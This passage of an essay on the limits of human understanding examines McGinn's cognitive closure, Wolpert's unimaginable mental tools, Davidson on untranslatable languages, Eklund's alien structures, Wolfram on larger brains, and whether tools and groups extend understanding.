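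The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to this comparison. A monkey understands neither electrons nor questions about electrons, so it is never puzzled by them, whereas people understand the question of how the brain produces consciousness. People can put questions into words, combine those words without limit and write down partial answers for others to improve. Perhaps a mind that can do this has no further barriers of the kind that stop other animals. But being able to ask a question doesn't guarantee being able to understand the answer. A child can ask why the sky is blue long before understanding how light scatters.

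Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses two limits. People might be unable to write down a true theory, or they might be able to write it down but never feel that they grasp it. Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn's arguments support at most the second limit. Quantum mechanics illustrates that limit, since physicists use it with great success although many say they can't picture what it describes. This is a strong reply for science, but a theory that people can use without grasping doesn't give them the explanation they may want.

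McGinn also doesn't fully argue for cognitive closure. *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta* (Arias Domínguez, 2019) notes that he presents it as an intuition, and objects that it fits poorly with the history of ideas. The philosopher Auguste Comte was wrong about a limit on human knowledge in 1835, when he wrote that nobody would ever learn the chemical composition of the stars. Within about thirty years, astronomers were determining it from starlight. But Comte doubted human instruments more than human concepts, so his mistake is only weak evidence against McGinn.

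McGinn's argument is hard to apply to programs, because he thinks people have no access to the property that matters, whereas every part of a program is open to inspection. Anyone can read the eight entries of Rule 30's table and observe every step. If people cannot grasp something about Rule 30, it must be a concept that would make sense of those steps. Nobody can give an example of such a concept, but that is what we would expect if McGinn is right, so the lack of examples is little evidence either way.

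### Wolpert's questions

Dennett's reply assumes that questions are enough. In his 2022 essay, Wolpert asks whether there is another mental tool, just as important as questions, that people cannot even imagine. A paramecium, a single-celled organism, cannot form the idea of a question, and people may be equally unable to form the idea of this other tool. Wolpert distinguishes this limit from ordinary ignorance. Nobody will ever know how many cells a particular dinosaur had, but anyone can understand what the number would mean. He also sets aside the halting problem and Gödel's theorems, because people can describe exactly what those results show to be impossible.

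Wolpert gives several reasons to expect such limits. Brains use a lot of energy, so evolution should have given people barely more intelligence than they needed to hunt and gather. Tools and culture have since greatly enlarged what people can do, but he doubts that they have added any new kind of ability. He also offers a statistical argument, which he admits is crude. Billions of other species have lived on Earth, and none of them could understand all of reality. By Laplace's rule of succession, if all n cases so far have had a property, the probability that the next one has it too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). This is close to 1 when n is in the billions, so he concludes that humans almost certainly can't understand all of reality either.

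By the same formula, we would conclude with equal confidence that humans have no mathematics, since no other species has written any. The formula works only if the next case is like the earlier ones, and whether humans are like other species in this respect is the question at issue. The point about energy is better, but it concerns what evolution selected for, so it can't show how far an ability that appeared for one purpose will extend to others.

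Wolpert also distrusts the form of human mathematics. Every statement is a finite sequence of symbols from a finite alphabet, and every proof is a finite sequence of statements. Human language has the same form. Wolpert suspects that people notice only the part of reality that suits this form, though reality may just happen to suit it. He compares people to ants that could describe the world only in terms of scent trails and were pleased to find that this worked. Category theory describes almost all fields of mathematics in terms of objects and arrows between them, which might equally show that mathematics is simple or that the people who made it are. He wonders what mathematics would be like with infinitely long proofs, or with statements that do not form a sequence at all.

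For computations this worry is less serious. A program is a finite text, and so is the record of any finite number of its steps, so the ant's problem does not arise in describing them. It could arise in proving things about endless behaviour. A being that could complete infinitely many steps could run Antihydra and see whether it halts, while people may have no finite proof. People could still understand the being's answer, "it never halts". Wolpert's strongest suspicion would be supported only if there were something about the program that people could not even state.

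Wolpert raises the objection that his own essay also consists of finite rows of symbols, so by its own argument it may miss something that would refute it. He replies that the mere possibility of a refutation is no reason to reject an argument. This is fair, but by the same standard, we shouldn't believe in unimaginable tools just because they are possible. He adds that such tools could still affect things people observe. For example, some events that seem random, or constants of nature that seem arbitrary, might make sense to a better mind. He expects people to design more intelligent successors, biological or artificial, within 50 to 100 years, and suggests asking them.

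### Whether a language can be untranslatable

Suppose such a successor said yes. One might doubt whether people could ever have grounds to believe that it had concepts they could not translate. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) the philosopher Donald Davidson argues that nobody can make sense of a system of concepts that is completely untranslatable. He assumes that having a system of concepts goes with having a language, and then argues roughly as follows:

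- To treat sounds or marks as a language, one has to connect them with beliefs and intentions. Doing so is already the beginning of a translation, so if none of it can succeed, there is no evidence of a language.
- An alien system of concepts would have to be largely true but untranslatable. But people understand what it is for a foreign sentence to be true through cases like this one: "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The second half translates the first. Without any translation, Davidson thinks, "true" loses its meaning here.

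Davidson also discusses languages that people can translate only in part. An interpreter always has to assume that the speaker agrees with them about most things. The interpreter can then always describe a remaining difference as a difference in either concepts or beliefs, and Davidson thinks nothing definite decides between the two descriptions.

If Davidson is right, nobody could meet speakers whose thoughts were all impossible for people to understand. But his argument allows for concepts that people can learn only by adding new words to their language, as they did with "momentum". It also sets no limit on the length of a translation. Translating a single alien word might take a million pages, and a reader who had checked every page might still not see why the word was useful. Nagel's example seems to count against the argument itself. If people with a permanent mental age of nine used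 Davidson's reasoning, they would wrongly conclude that there could be no thoughts like those of general relativity.

Recent work on alien languages concerns their structure rather than total failure of translation. Eklund (2024), in *Three Kinds of Alienness*, calls one language alien relative to another if it has additional kinds of expressions or additional ways of combining them. One human-made language can be alien to another in this sense. For example, a logic with only whole sentences and the words "and", "or" and "not" cannot express "every even number is the sum of two odd numbers" as a statement about each number. Adding "every" gives it a new kind of expression, not just a new name. As Eklund points out in *The metaphysics of talking to aliens*, someone who knew exactly how every human language works would still not know how every possible language works.

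NDPR's review of Eklund's book *Alien Structure* retells a thought experiment from the book. An explorer reports that aliens as advanced as people have a language without nouns, verbs or adjectives. The aliens have learned a human language, and find it incredible that anything in reality could make its sentences true. Eklund thinks such alien languages are possible, because it would be a miracle if every possible kind of language were already familiar to us.

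This is a good reason to expect unfamiliar structures, but not to expect that people could never learn them. But the story does suggest an answer to Davidson. Aliens who spoke both languages could tell people that some alien sentences have no human translation, and people would have grounds to believe them if the aliens were reliable about everything else. Even if people could refer to whatever those sentences describe, understanding them might require mental abilities that people lack.

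Programming languages are simpler to translate, at least for a machine to run, because an interpreter for any universal language can be written in any other. Wolfram extends this to nature in *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, where he calls the weather an alien intelligence because he thinks its computations are as sophisticated as a brain's. His principle of computational equivalence implies that translation between the two should be possible in theory, but he doubts how far anyone can take it in practice. Davidson's argument would not apply to the weather, since there is no reason to think that a storm means anything. To understand a storm or a cellular automaton, people need a description that helps them reason about it, and no speaker can tell them whether it is right.

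### What a larger brain would add

Wolfram also asks what would change if people had the same kind of brain with many more neurons. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, Wolfram starts from the idea that brains turn a flood of sensory data into a single stream of decisions, and succeed because the world contains pockets of reducibility. A larger brain could keep more of these pockets in mind. He expects three main changes:

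- More words. Human languages have about 30,000 common words, and a larger brain might manage millions. It could then say in one word what people say in a phrase, although its words would take longer to learn and would make it harder to express small differences.
- More working memory, which would allow phrases to be nested more deeply.
- More abstraction, including analogies between fields that no single person has time to learn.

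None of this would remove computational irreducibility. A brain that worked a million times faster than a person, but used no shortcut, would compute only a thousand times as many rows of Rule 30 in the same time, because the work grows with the square of the number of rows. Wolfram does not think a larger brain could escape such limits by thinking differently. He guesses that deeply unfamiliar kinds of grammar would soon require arbitrary computation just to work out what a sentence means.

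Extra words may also add less than they seem to. With 30,000 words, people can already form 900 million two-word phrases, far more than the number of words in a vocabulary of several million. So a larger vocabulary mostly saves time and memory, and a patient person could use a longer description instead. Working memory may matter more, since someone who has to keep ten things in mind at once to see how they fit together may gain nothing from reading them one at a time. Wolfram gives the example of quadcopters, small aircraft with four rotors. People could not fly them until digital controllers took over most of the work, because the controls, though understandable, are too many to adjust at once.

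Wolfram's answer lies between Deutsch's and McGinn's. He thinks that people can reach some abstractions through education alone, while others may require a brain above a certain capacity. A larger mind could give people a rough account of its thoughts, but people might understand it only as well as a dog that hears a conversation about philosophy and recognises "sit" and "fetch". His evidence is thin. He points out that neural networks have gained new abilities as they grew, but current networks differ from brains in many ways, and there is no human brain of twice the size to test. He also says that most higher abstractions he has learned did not feel different in structure once he understood them. That is some evidence that people have not yet come close to a barrier, but it covers only abstractions that he managed to understand.

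### One mind or many

Much of the disagreement comes from what each side counts as a human mind. Deutsch includes computers and any hardware people might add to their brains. McGinn's definition is about a type of mind and its ways of forming concepts, so he could accept that a person with such hardware would understand more, but reply that this person had a different type of mind. In a footnote, Aaronson asks why philosophers should allow people pencil and paper but not a computer. There is no obvious way to decide which tools to allow, and without any tools, people could not even multiply large numbers reliably.

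In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that tools can be part of a mind. They imagined Otto, a man with a failing memory who writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the address is one of Otto's beliefs even before he looks. This is plausible for an address, which Otto can use as soon as he reads it. But if the notebook contained the proof of Wolfram's axiom, he could look up any step and still have no idea why the theorem holds, because storing a proof doesn't turn it into an explanation. A tool can still store an explanation or help someone find one.

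A similar question arises for groups. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work or judged all the evidence alone. He concluded that either a group can know something that none of its members knows, or people can know things without having the evidence themselves. Both options are acceptable for knowledge, but it is harder to say that a group understands a program if each member understands one piece and nobody can explain how the pieces fit together. But to understand the whole program without holding it all in mind at once, one person only needs to understand the main parts and be able to look into any part when a question about it comes up.

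A limit on working memory doesn't rule out large explanations, as long as each part has a short description that a reader can use without looking inside it. If an explanation is organized in levels and each part consists of four smaller parts, ten levels are enough for more than a million pieces, and the reader never has to think about more than four at once. Engineers understand computers this way, from programs down to transistors.

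The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon wrote in 1962 that if the world contains important complex systems that do not divide into levels, they may largely escape human understanding. Adding people or notebooks would help little with such a system, because people can share the work only if each can tell the others what a part does in far fewer words than it takes to list its contents. Wolfram searched the proof of his axiom for larger pieces that could be summarized this way and found none that helped.
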